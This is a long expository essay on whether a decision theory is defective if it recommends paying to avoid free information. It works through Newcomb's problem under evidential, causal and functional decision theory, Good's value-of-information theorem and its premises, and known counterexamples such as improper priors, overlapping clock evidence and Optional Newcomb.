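# Whether a decision theory is defective if it places a negative value on information

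## Decision theories, the value of information and the criterion in question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists also use "a decision theory" to mean a particular rule for ranking an agent's options, given its beliefs and goals. Several such rules compete, and people have looked for tests that would separate the good ones from the bad. One test is whether an agent following the rule would ever pay to avoid learning a relevant fact before choosing. Under some decision theories it would, in certain situations, and several authors count this against those theories, since it seems obvious that an agent should be glad to learn such a fact for free.

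A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who thinks rain as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each outcome. Yudkowsky's (2010) manuscript *Timeless Decision Theory* illustrates this with ice cream. Suppose someone assigns utility 10 to chocolate, 5 to vanilla and 0 to nothing. A 10% chance of chocolate then has an expected utility of 1, and a 30% chance of vanilla has 1.5, so this person should swap the first for the second. They should also swap a 90% chance of vanilla, which has an expected utility of 4.5, for a 50% chance of chocolate, which has 5.

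According to Arbital's online article *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, almost everyone in the debate agrees that a rational agent maximises expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating the expected utility of an act the agent has not yet performed.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that exposed this disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would leave box A behind. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), 99% of her past forecasts were right. Nothing the agent does now can change what is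 in the boxes. The agent can take only box B, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both boxes, which they call two-boxing.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes the agent should expect given the news that it performs them. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, and holds fixed whatever they cannot affect. To put the difference in a formula, let K be a description of the factors that matter to the agent and that its act cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem there are two such descriptions, "box B is full" and "box B is empty". Let u(A & K) be the utility the agent can expect from act A if K is true, averaged over everything that A can still affect. The value of A according to EDT is

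V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × u(A & K)

where the sum runs over every K, and Cr(K | A) is the agent's credence in K given that it performs A. The value according to CDT is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

The formulas differ in one term. EDT lets the act count as evidence about factors it does not influence, and CDT does not. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the difference to whether the states heading the columns of a decision table like the one above must be probabilistically independent of the acts or only causally independent. According to Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), both theories recommend the act with the best distribution over outcomes, but CDT holds fixed the things outside the agent's control.

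With dollars standing in for utility, EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it recommends one-boxing. Under CDT, the agent's credence p that box B is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Agents who follow EDT mostly leave with $1,000,000 and those who follow CDT mostly leave with $1,000, but philosophers still disagree about whether this settles which theory is right.

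EDT looks worse in a different problem. In this one, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smoking is a symptomatic act, meaning that it is evidence for a state of the world it does not cause. Under EDT, at least in its standard form, the agent should not smoke because smoking would be bad news. Under CDT, the agent should smoke because refraining would not prevent the lesion.

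Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed partly out of Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless" theory, recommends one-boxing in the first problem and smoking in the second. It ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, taking into account everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither influences the other. A predictor who models the agent accurately in effect does the same calculation as the agent, so an agent who follows FDT treats her forecast as varying with its own decision. The lesion does not model the agent and is only statistically linked to smoking, so the agent assumes the same probability of cancer whether it smokes or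 not.

FDT is less exact than its two rivals in one respect. To apply it, an agent has to work out what would be true if a procedure had a given output, even one it does not actually have. The Arbital introduction for philosophers concedes that no general method for doing this exists yet. It adds that many philosophers who write about CDT also take the causal "what if" for granted.

### Free information and its value

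Free information costs nothing to get and does not itself change the options or their payoffs. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of the novel you are reading, or the details of your own surprise party. Accepting would cost you no money, but the information is not free in this sense, because knowing the ending makes the rest of the novel less enjoyable. You may well refuse for that reason, and your refusal would not be evidence of anything odd in how you make decisions.

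The value of information is the expected utility of learning and then choosing, minus the expected utility of choosing without learning. For example, someone about to leave the house with the blinds still down has a credence of 0.4 that it is raining. Walking without an umbrella has utility 10 if it is dry and 0 if it is raining. Carrying one is a nuisance, with utility 7 if it is dry and 5 if it is raining.

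Without looking outside, the person gets an expected utility of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2 from carrying the umbrella and 0.6 × 10 = 6 from leaving it behind, so carrying it is slightly better. If they look outside first, they will take the umbrella if they see rain and leave it if they don't. That plan has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, so the value of looking is 8 − 6.2 = 1.8.

Looking can still bring bad news. If the person sees rain, their expected utility falls from 6.2 to 5. But the value of looking is an average taken beforehand over everything the person might see, so this fall does not make it negative. Bradley and Steele use a bet on coloured marbles to make the same point, that an agent can be unlucky in what it learns and still have been right to want to learn it.

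The calculation also depends on a prediction of what the person will do after looking. Someone who knew that seeing rain would perversely make them leave the umbrella behind would have to use a different number in the calculation, and might do better to keep the blind down. For agents without such quirks, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never has negative value if they maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization. An agent who conditionalizes replaces each credence with their earlier credence conditional on what they have learned.

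### The criterion and where it comes from

The criterion in question is that a decision theory is defective if it implies that an agent should give up utility to avoid free information before a choice. An agent that values information at −5, for example, will give up anything less than 5 units of utility to avoid it. An agent that values information at zero is indifferent to receiving it, so the criterion does not apply.

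The best-known wording comes from Yudkowsky, at the end of a long case against CDT. He describes assigning negative value to information as "being willing to pay not to confront reality" and calls it a terrible sign about a decision theory. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In 90% of cases the predictor fills box B beforehand, according to her forecast, and in the other 10% she waits and fills it according to what the agent does. A CDT agent that does not know which case it is in will take only box B, because a 10% chance of directly causing a million dollars to appear is worth $100,000 in expectation, far more than the $1,000 in box A. The predictor foresees this choice, so the agent gets the million in both cases.

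Now suppose that, before the predictor moves, a friend offers to say truthfully whether the predictor will move first or second. With probability 0.9 the agent will hear that the predictor moves first. It will then take both boxes, as she will have foreseen, and get $1,000. With probability 0.1 it will hear that the predictor moves second, take only box B and get $1,000,000. If her forecasts are always right, the expected result of listening is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,900, against $1,000,000 for not listening. The friend's information is therefore worth −$899,100, and an agent who follows CDT should pay up to almost $899,100 to keep the friend quiet.

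In this example, the friend speaks before the predictor acts, so by listening the agent influences what the predictor will foresee and hence what she will put in the box. The information costs nothing to get, but it is disputable whether getting it leaves the payoffs unchanged, as the definition of free information requires.

Yudkowsky does not claim the general idea as his own. He reports that he thought of the example immediately after seeing a paper's title, which was something to the effect that dynamic inconsistency can lead to negative information values. He no longer knew whose paper it was. The manuscript repeatedly links negative information values to dynamic inconsistency. He writes that CDT produces no dynamic inconsistency, no willingness to pay precommitment costs and no negative information values in problems where an agent's fate depends only on acts it has already performed.

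An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it plans one choice but prefers another when the time comes, even though nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yudkowsky puts such a person into a game that has a 34% chance of continuing past its first stage. If it does, a switch determines whether the player gets the sure $2,400 or the gamble. The player pays a penny before the first stage to set the switch to the gamble and, if the game continues, pays another penny to set it back. A precommitment cost is what an agent gives up to bind its later self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Paying to stay ignorant resembles both, because the agent gives something up to stop itself from acting later as it knows it would.

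Advocates of FDT have since presented the point as an advantage of their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their overview that FDT agents "assign non-negative value to information" and have no need of binding precommitments. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* lists the possibility of negative value of information among the severe technical problems of CDT, along with the complaint that CDT can send an agent's calculations into an infinite loop.

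Bradley and Steele, who have no stake in that dispute, also support the idea. They write about agents whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability to capture, and their first premise is "Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational". They find it hard to see how such a payment could be worthwhile, because a sensible person who expected the evidence to be unhelpful would simply ignore it. They judge theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence less harshly than theories that require the agent to avoid it. The criterion stated above covers only theories that require avoidance, meaning those that rank paying above looking, rather than ranking the two equally or not at all. It is also narrower than David Lewis's older charge that EDT recommends an ostrich's policy of managing the news, since an agent can manage the news by its choice of act without refusing to learn anything.

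### How much a single case would prove

The criterion leaves open whether a theory is defective if it tells an agent to pay to avoid information in only one situation. On a strict reading, one such case refutes the theory. Bradley and Steele's premise comes closest to this reading. If paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational, then a theory that requires it gives wrong advice at least once, and a correct theory of rational choice never does.

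On a milder reading, the case counts against the theory but does not settle whether it is defective. One would then weigh the case against the theory's advice in other problems and the faults of its rivals. Yudkowsky's phrase "terrible sign" suggests something like this reading, since a sign can be strong evidence of a defect without proving it.

One could also hold that the case counts only if the situation is fair. Yudkowsky argues for such a limit when discussing a related fault, that of an agent who wishes it had a different decision procedure. He imagines a superintelligence that threatens to kill a parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without any thought for the consequences. Any parent able to adopt the alphabetical rule for the occasion would have reason to do so. He does not think this shows anything wrong with attending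 to consequences, and he concludes that a test is far too broad if it condemns a theory whenever some dilemma makes its followers wish for a different one. The definition of free information already excludes the crudest parallels, such as a case where someone fines everybody who looks, since looking is then not free.

The remaining dispute is over which problems are fair. Yudkowsky calls a problem action-determined if nothing about the agent affects the outcome except the acts it has actually performed, and decision-determined if the outcome may also depend on what sort of decision the agent makes, including one that is predicted before the agent makes it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedure, but they see nothing unfair in treating agents according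 to predictions of what they will do. Some defenders of CDT reply that such a predictor rewards irrationality. On the fairness reading, then, the friend's offer counts against CDT only for someone who already accepts that Newcomb's problem is a fair test.

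## Good's theorem and the conditions it needs

If a decision theory recommends paying to avoid free information, then either the theory rejects a premise of Good's theorem or a premise is false in that case. The premises are easy to overlook because the theorem sounds like common sense and its proof is only four lines long.

Philosophers had been asking why it is better to act on more evidence for half a century before Good gave his answer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the question to C. D. Broad in 1914 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. In 1931 Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, illustrated it with a playing card. A card from a full pack lies face down on a table, so the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back, and knows that only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. Each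 probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so it needs explaining why anyone should prefer to act on the second. Hosiasson answered that someone who bets repeatedly, and always takes the gamble with the highest expected gain, can expect to gain at least as much in total by using the additional evidence as by ignoring it.

Frank Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a two-page manuscript from the 1920s published posthumously, contains much the same result as Good's theorem. L. J. Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Good wrote his three-page note of 1967 in reply to A. J. Ayer, who had asked at a conference why a bettor should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Good said that all seventeen distinguished philosophers of science in that discussion, including Ayer, had missed the connection with expected utility.

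### The proof

Suppose an agent must choose one act a from a fixed menu and does not know which of several states K is true. It can choose now, or first make an observation with several possible results e, exactly one of which will occur. As before, u(a & K) is the utility the agent can expect from act a in state K, and Cr is the agent's credence.

1. If the agent chooses now, it picks the act with the highest expected utility. The value of choosing now is

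   N = max_a Σ_K Cr(K) × u(a & K)

2. The agent's credence in each state is an average of the credences it would have after each result, weighted by the probability of that result: Cr(K) = Σ_e Cr(e) × Cr(K | e). Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a by the credences the agent would have after result e, which is Σ_K Cr(K | e) × u(a & K). Then

   N = max_a Σ_e Cr(e) × EU(a | e)

3. If the agent looks first, it can pick a different act after each result, and it will pick whichever is then best. The value of looking first is

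   L = Σ_e Cr(e) × max_a EU(a | e)

4. Let a* be the act the agent would choose now. After any result e, a* is still on the menu, so the best act is at least as good as a*. In symbols, max_a EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e). Multiplying both sides by Cr(e) and adding up over the results gives L ≥ N.

N is the maximum of some averages and L is the average of the corresponding maxima, so L is never less than N. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government choosing from a list of tax regimes to maximize its citizens' total income. If it gives each State the regime that is best for that State, the total cannot be lower than under the best uniform regime, because every citizen lives in exactly one State.

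The value of information, L − N, is zero when the same act is optimal after every result the agent thinks possible, and positive otherwise.

### A bet on a coin

Someone has tossed a fair coin out of the agent's sight. The agent may take or decline a bet that wins $6 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. Dollars again stand in for utility. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $10 = −$2, so an agent with no further information declines it and gets nothing.

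A witness saw the coin and will report on it for free. She is right 80% of the time whichever way it landed, so the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each possible report.

| Witness's report | Credence in heads | Value of the bet | What the agent does | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.8 | 0.8 × $6 − 0.2 × $10 = $2.80 | Takes the bet | $2.80 |
| "Tails" | 0.2 | 0.2 × $6 − 0.8 × $10 = −$6.80 | Declines | $0 |

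Listening to the witness first is worth 0.5 × $2.80 + 0.5 × $0 = $1.40. Choosing without her report is worth $0, so the report is worth $1.40.

A less reliable witness might be worth nothing. The agent takes the bet only if its credence in heads is above 0.625, the point at which the expected win and the expected loss are equal. If the witness were right only 60% of the time, the agent would decline the bet whatever she said, so it would gain nothing by asking her. A witness who was always right would be worth $3.

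Ramsey derived the result from a curve, φ(p), which gives the expected utility of the best act when the agent's credence in some proposition is p. For the coin bet, φ is flat at zero until p reaches 0.625, then rises in a straight line to $6 at p = 1. The witness moves the agent's credence from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. A straight line between the points on the curve at 0.2 and 0.8 passes $1.40 above the curve at 0.5, and this gap is the value of the witness's evidence. Ramsey considered an agent who can adjust its action by small degrees, so that the curve bends upwards everywhere. For such an agent, any evidence that changes its credence has a positive value.

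### What each premise does

Expected utility matters most in the last line, which requires the agent to value a plan at the plain average of what it is worth after each result. Otherwise, choosing well after each result might not produce a good overall plan. For example, an agent who also cares about the spread of possible outcomes may dislike a plan that is better after every result.

The agent's credences have to be sharp, because the first line needs a single number for each act. If the agent could only place its credence in heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, the bet would be worth anything from −$3.60 to $1.20, and it would be unclear whether taking or declining it was best.

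The third line depends on what the agent expects to do after looking. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain beforehand that it will conditionalize and then maximise expected utility. In his counterexample, a prisoner of the villain Khan expects a worm in his brain to make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever he observes. He would take the coin bet only after hearing "tails", which makes the witness worth 0.5 × −$6.80 = −$3.40 to him. The agent's later self must also have the same aims and follow the same rule, because the third line uses the same utilities and maximises in the same way as the first. If the agent expected to develop a taste for gambling while it listened, and so to take the bet whatever the witness said, it would value her report at −$2.

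The theorem does not need strict conditionalization. Skyrms replaces it with a condition he calls M. Under M, the agent's present credence in a proposition, given that its later credence will be x, must also be x. In other words, the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. The coin bet satisfies M because heads is 80% likely given that the agent will end up 80% confident of heads. Ulysses violates M because he expects the Sirens to stop him believing that the rocks are dangerous, but thinks the rocks will still be dangerous. If M is satisfied, the theorem holds even when the agent cannot put what it has learned into words. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to another kind of uncertain evidence, where the agent learns only how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

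The information must be free, so getting it must not change the options or their payoffs. Skyrms cites a film comedy in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The agent must also still be able to make the choice afterwards. Skyrms imagines an agent who can always get more free information and can put off its decision for any finite time. If it always treated the theorem as a reason to look again, it would never act.

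Finally, looking must not influence the states or be evidence about them, because the proof uses the same credences whether or not the agent looks. The friend's offer in Yudkowsky's variant of Newcomb's problem breaks this condition, since the predictor's forecast depends on whether the agent listens.

### Where the premises hide

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that the third line of the proof is a shortcut. It averages over Cr(e), the agent's present credences in the possible results. A full calculation would use the agent's credences in those results on the supposition that it looks, and these may be different.

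Schwarz redoes the proof using such suppositions and finds that it needs two conditions. First, each result must be equally probable whether we suppose that the agent looks or that it picks any given act without looking. Second, if e is true, an act must offer the same prospects whether or not the agent has found out e.

Schwarz adapts a case from Bradley and Steele in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography does better not to read a summary of the novel's plot first, because the summary would spoil it. This case breaks the second condition. If reading a spoiled novel counts as a different act from reading an unspoiled one, then reading the summary changes which acts are available, and the theorem still does not apply. The first condition fails for an agent who follows EDT and can peek into box B in Newcomb's problem, because the box is more likely to be empty given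 that the agent peeks. In another of Schwarz's cases, looking out of the window to see if it is raining is evidence about an earlier prediction, and an agent who follows CDT does better not to look.

He finds another, less obvious premise in the first line. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes, black or white, the agent would take with no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who has seen where the dollar is gives the agent a note that names a colour, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is right. An agent that follows CDT and leaves the note unread will take the box the psychologist expected and get $1. If it reads the note, it will take the box the note names, for an expected $0.90.

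Reading the note does not move the money or change its value. But suppose the agent has no idea beforehand which box it would take. Each box is then worth $0.50 by the agent's present credences, so the first line of the proof puts the value of choosing now at $0.50. Choosing now is actually worth $1, because the dollar will be in whichever box the agent is inclined to take. If the agent reads the note, it follows the note instead of its inclination, and the note is right only nine times in ten.

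Skyrms concluded that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general, as long as the information is free and bears only on which state is true. Schwarz calls Skyrms's argument "hand-wavy". The case of the note supports Schwarz, at least where an agent's choice is evidence about the states.

### Finitely additive credences and improper priors

The second line of the proof treats Cr(K) as an average over the possible results, which requires the agent's credences in those results to add up to 1. When there are infinitely many results, the credences may not add up to 1.

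Standard probability theory assumes countable additivity, which means that if the events in an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists, most famously Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists. Their weaker rule allows an agent to be certain that a number is a positive integer and to regard every positive integer as equally likely, with a credence of 0 in each. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2008) showed that a Bayesian whose credences are only finitely additive may pay not to learn something.

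The coin bet becomes an example if we add a machine that picks a positive integer. If the coin fell heads, the machine picked 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If the coin fell tails, every positive integer was equally likely, in the sense just described.

Suppose the agent learns that the number is 7. This had a probability of 1/128 if the coin fell heads and 0 if it fell tails, so the agent becomes certain of heads and takes the bet. It would do the same after any other number. But taking the bet whatever the number is amounts to betting on a fair coin, and that bet is worth −$2. Seeing the number is therefore worth −$2, and the agent should pay anything less than $2 to avoid seeing it.

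Probability theorists call the agent's credences non-conglomerable because its credence in heads is 0.5 now but would be 1 given any number it could learn. In the proof, the credences in the separate numbers add up to only 0.5, so the average in the second line leaves out the 0.5 probability that the coin fell tails and the bet loses.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld found the same problem with improper priors. An improper prior gives each possibility a weight, but the weights add up to infinity, so they are not probabilities. Statisticians use such priors to represent ignorance about a quantity, and Bayes's rule often turns them into ordinary probabilities once some data come in.

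An agent gives every possible value of a secret positive integer a weight of 1. Someone tosses a fair coin, independently of the number. If it lands tails, a screen shows the secret number. If it lands heads, the screen shows which block of four contains the number, with 1 standing for 1 to 4, 2 for 5 to 8, and so on. When the screen shows 7, either the coin landed tails and the number is 7, or it landed heads and the number is 25, 26, 27 or 28. These five possibilities have equal weight and the coin landed heads in four of them, so the agent's credence in heads becomes 0.8. The same holds for any number on the screen. The agent will therefore always value the bet at $2.80 and take it, even though the coin is fair whatever the secret number is, and the bet loses $2 on average.

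The difficulty disappears if the secret number has an upper limit. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4,000. A number above 1,000 can then appear on the screen only if the coin fell tails, so the agent will decline the bet when it sees one. Numbers up to 1,000 appear 62.5% of the time and still lead to a credence of 0.8 in heads. Looking at the screen is now worth 0.625 × $2.80 = $1.75, and the value would be the same with a limit of four million. With no limit, no number is high enough to rule out heads, and the value falls to −$2.

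This is hard to blame on a decision theory, because EDT and CDT agree about the coin bet and, according to both, an agent with these credences should leave the screen off. The examples can be used to argue for countable additivity, or to warn statisticians against treating an improper prior as a description of what someone believes. Anyone who rejects countable additivity has to give up Good's theorem for infinite sets of results.

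### Evidence that does not form a partition

A set of propositions is a partition if exactly one of them must be true. Good assumes that the things an agent might learn form a partition and that an agent who looks learns which one is true. The witness's two possible reports meet this condition. Ahmed and Salow describe an observation that doesn't, using an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson.

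The agent glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, which the agent numbers from 0 to 59. From a glance, the agent can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If the hand points at 53, the agent learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. If it points at 52, the agent learns that it points at 51, 52 or 53. These two pieces of evidence overlap, and an agent who has one of them cannot tell that it doesn't have the other. If it could, it could work out the exact position, since only a hand at 52 produces the evidence "51, 52 or 53", and a quick glance surely can't reveal that much.

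Ahmed and Salow now offer two bets, one that the number is odd and one that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each outcome and buys neither bet. If it looks while the hand is at 53, two of the three positions left open are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, because odd numbers have even neighbours and vice versa. The agent knows this in advance, so it knows that looking will cost it 60 cents. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gets the same sure loss from a clock with only four positions.

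Suppose the coin bet is now on the hand's position, so that the agent wins $6 if the number is even and loses $10 if it is odd. If the hand is at an odd number, a glance raises the agent's credence in "even" to 2/3. The bet then seems worth $0.67, so the agent takes it and loses $10. If the hand is at an even number, the credence in "even" falls to 1/3 and the agent declines. The glance is therefore worth 0.5 × −$10 = −$5. The proof again fails because of the credences in the results. Each of the 60 things the agent might learn has a credence of 3/60, so together they add up to 3 rather than 1. Skyrms's condition M also fails, because the number is certain to be odd given that the agent will be two-thirds confident of "even".

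One may object that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow grant that this view is natural, but they think their description of the glance is natural too, and the two conflict. They do not try to settle which is right, because they want to show only that "look before you leap" is not a platitude. For that, the truth about blurred perception only has to be unobvious.

A second objection is that an agent can't act on credences it can't identify. Ahmed and Salow reply with an old story about a dog that comes to a place where three paths meet, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without knowing that it has one. They also give a version of the case in which the agent knows what it will prefer. When the number is odd, the agent gets a slightly longer look, which lets it identify the exact position,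 though the extra time is too short for it to notice. After the look, it is certain of odd if the number is odd and has a credence of 0.67 in odd if the number is even, so it will always buy the bet on odd. Before the look, that is a bad plan, because it has equal chances of winning 40 cents and losing 60.

The strongest objection concerns perception. Someone who glances at a clock will probably be most confident of the hand's true position. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in that position and 0.1 in each neighbouring one would make the right bet, and so should look. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but they calculate that whenever the credence in each neighbour is above 0.25, the problem returns at some price for the bets. An agent might have good reason for such credences, for example if its guesses in earlier tests were right one time in three and never wrong by more than one position. The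 objection therefore makes such cases look rarer but doesn't rule them out.

Schwarz has a different reason to doubt that the answers to a question ever form a partition in realistic cases. Someone who learns who the villain is also learns that they now know it. If that second fact is part of what they learn, then each thing they might learn is true only if they look, so the possible answers don't cover the case where they don't look. Often this does no harm. For example, an agent who hears the witness also learns that it has heard her, but that has no bearing on the coin. It matters for the crime novel because the reader's enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is.

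Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, works out how far evidence can depart from a partition before it does damage. He considers the set of states that an agent still thinks possible after it has received its evidence, and he proves that information never lowers the agent's expected payoff if three conditions hold:

- The agent never rules out the true state.
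- If the agent knows something in one state, it also knows it in every other state that it then thinks possible.
- Any two of the sets that the agent might be left with either have no state in common, or one of them contains the other.

If any of the three conditions fails, the agent would do better with less information in at least one decision. The clock satisfies the first and violates the other two.

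Some evidence that is not a partition passes the test. In an example from Geanakoplos, scientists will notice gamma rays if the ozone layer is disintegrating, but if it is intact they will not notice the absence of rays, so they will remain unsure whether it is intact. Suppose both states are equally likely, and a bet wins 1 if the layer is disintegrating and loses 2 if it is not. The scientists take the bet when they see rays and decline it otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.5. Without the chance to see rays they would always decline, so the information helps them even though they process it badly.

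Geanakoplos treats all such departures as errors, and notes that an agent aware of them could correct its evidence until it formed a partition. Ahmed and Salow think that the clock gives overlapping evidence even to an agent who makes no mistakes, and they propose replacing Good's advice with a rule about making one's act depend on the answer to a question. If they are right about the clock, an agent who conditionalises and maximises expected utility without error should sometimes pay not to look. EDT and CDT give the same advice about bets on a clock, so both would be defective under a strict reading of the criterion, unless the fault lies in this account of evidence.

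## Evidential decision theory and the choice not to look in Newcomb's box

EDT and CDT differ on whether an agent should look inside box B, the opaque box, in Newcomb's problem. In a version from Skyrms, the experimenter offers the agent a look before it chooses, and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An agent that follows EDT would presumably refuse, because it can foresee that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and people who take both boxes almost always find box B empty.

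Skyrms uses the refusal to look to show that Good's theorem fails in the theory of Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave EDT its standard form. He also cites a 1980 paper by Adams and Rosenkrantz for this result. Jeffrey wanted to keep causal notions out of the logic of decision, so he treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions.

### Where the proof breaks

Good's proof begins with Cr(K), a credence in each state that is the same for every act. Jeffrey's theory puts Cr(K | a) in its place, so the credence varies with the act. Let a be the act of choosing something without looking, and let e be what the agent would see if it looked. Write V(a | e) for the value of the act, according to EDT, once the agent has learned e. The value of choosing now is

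N = max_a Σ_e Cr(e | a) × V(a | e)

and the value of looking first is

L = Σ_e Cr(e | look) × max_a V(a | e)

After any result e, the best act is still at least as good as a*, the act the agent would have chosen blind. Good could multiply both sides of that comparison by the same weights, Cr(e), and sum over the results. Here the weights are Cr(e | a*) for a* and Cr(e | look) for looking, so N can be greater than L if the favorable results are much more likely given a* than given that the agent looks.

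That is what happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the agent looks.

| Plan | Credence that box B is full | Gain if full | Gain if empty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take only box B | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both boxes | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

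Looking brings in $1,000 more than the first plan whether the box is full or empty, but it lowers the credence that the box is full from 0.99 to 0.01. The value of looking is therefore $11,000 − $990,000, or −$979,000.

The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If she is right with probability r, the value of looking is $1,001,000 − r × $2,000,000 for any r above 0.5005, the point at which EDT begins to recommend one-boxing. Under EDT, an agent whose predictor is right 60% of the time should still pay up to $199,000 to avoid looking.

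This information is free in the sense the criterion requires, because the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty. Looking is only evidence about her forecast, whereas listening to the friend in Yudkowsky's story influenced the forecast. This case is therefore a clearer objection to EDT than the friend's offer is to CDT.

### Visible boxes and Optional Newcomb

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) discusses a Newcomb problem in which the agent can see what is in box B when it chooses. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes there. An agent who sees a million dollars in box B is certain the money is there whichever act it considers, so taking only box B provides no further evidence of it. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) points out that people insane enough to leave the visible $1,000 behind would end up richer than followers of either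 theory, because the predictor would have filled the box for them. According to Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, this undermines a widespread view that EDT is the theory for people moved by "why ain'cha rich?", the question with which one-boxers taunt two-boxers. FDT recommends taking only box B even when its contents are visible.

The agent in that problem cannot choose whether to see the contents. Isaacs and Levinstein add this choice in a case they call Optional Newcomb. The experimenters will show the agent what is in box B unless it pays them $1. The agent then takes either box B alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and she predicts both the payment and the final choice very reliably.

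An agent who knows that it will follow EDT throughout should pay the dollar to avoid looking. With the 99% predictor, if it pays, it takes only box B without looking and expects $989,999, while if it keeps the dollar, it expects $11,000. It should pay any price below $979,000. Skyrms's agent could avoid the information for free by declining an offer. Here EDT ranks paying to stay ignorant above looking for free, which is a defect under the criterion.

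### What the dollar buys

Isaacs and Levinstein explain that the agent pays to stop its later self from making a choice that it now considers worse. If it could, it would keep the dollar, let the experimenters open the box, and commit its later self to taking only box B, whatever it contains. An agent with that commitment would expect $990,000 whether or not it looked, so looking would have a value of zero. If the agent can't commit its later self, its next best option is not to look.

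All sides accept that it would be worth committing to one-boxing *before* the predictor makes her forecast. Yudkowsky observes that even a follower of CDT has good reason to do this, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. In Optional Newcomb, the box is already full or empty when the agent decides whether to pay. Committing at that stage can only provide evidence that the box is full, and CDT gives no weight to evidence of that kind.

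The difference appears when the agent uses one theory to decide about the dollar and expects to use another to choose between the boxes.

| Theory when deciding whether to pay | Theory it expects to follow later | Value of seeing the contents |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | −$979,000 |
| EDT | CDT | $0 |
| CDT | EDT | $1,000 |
| CDT | CDT | $0 |

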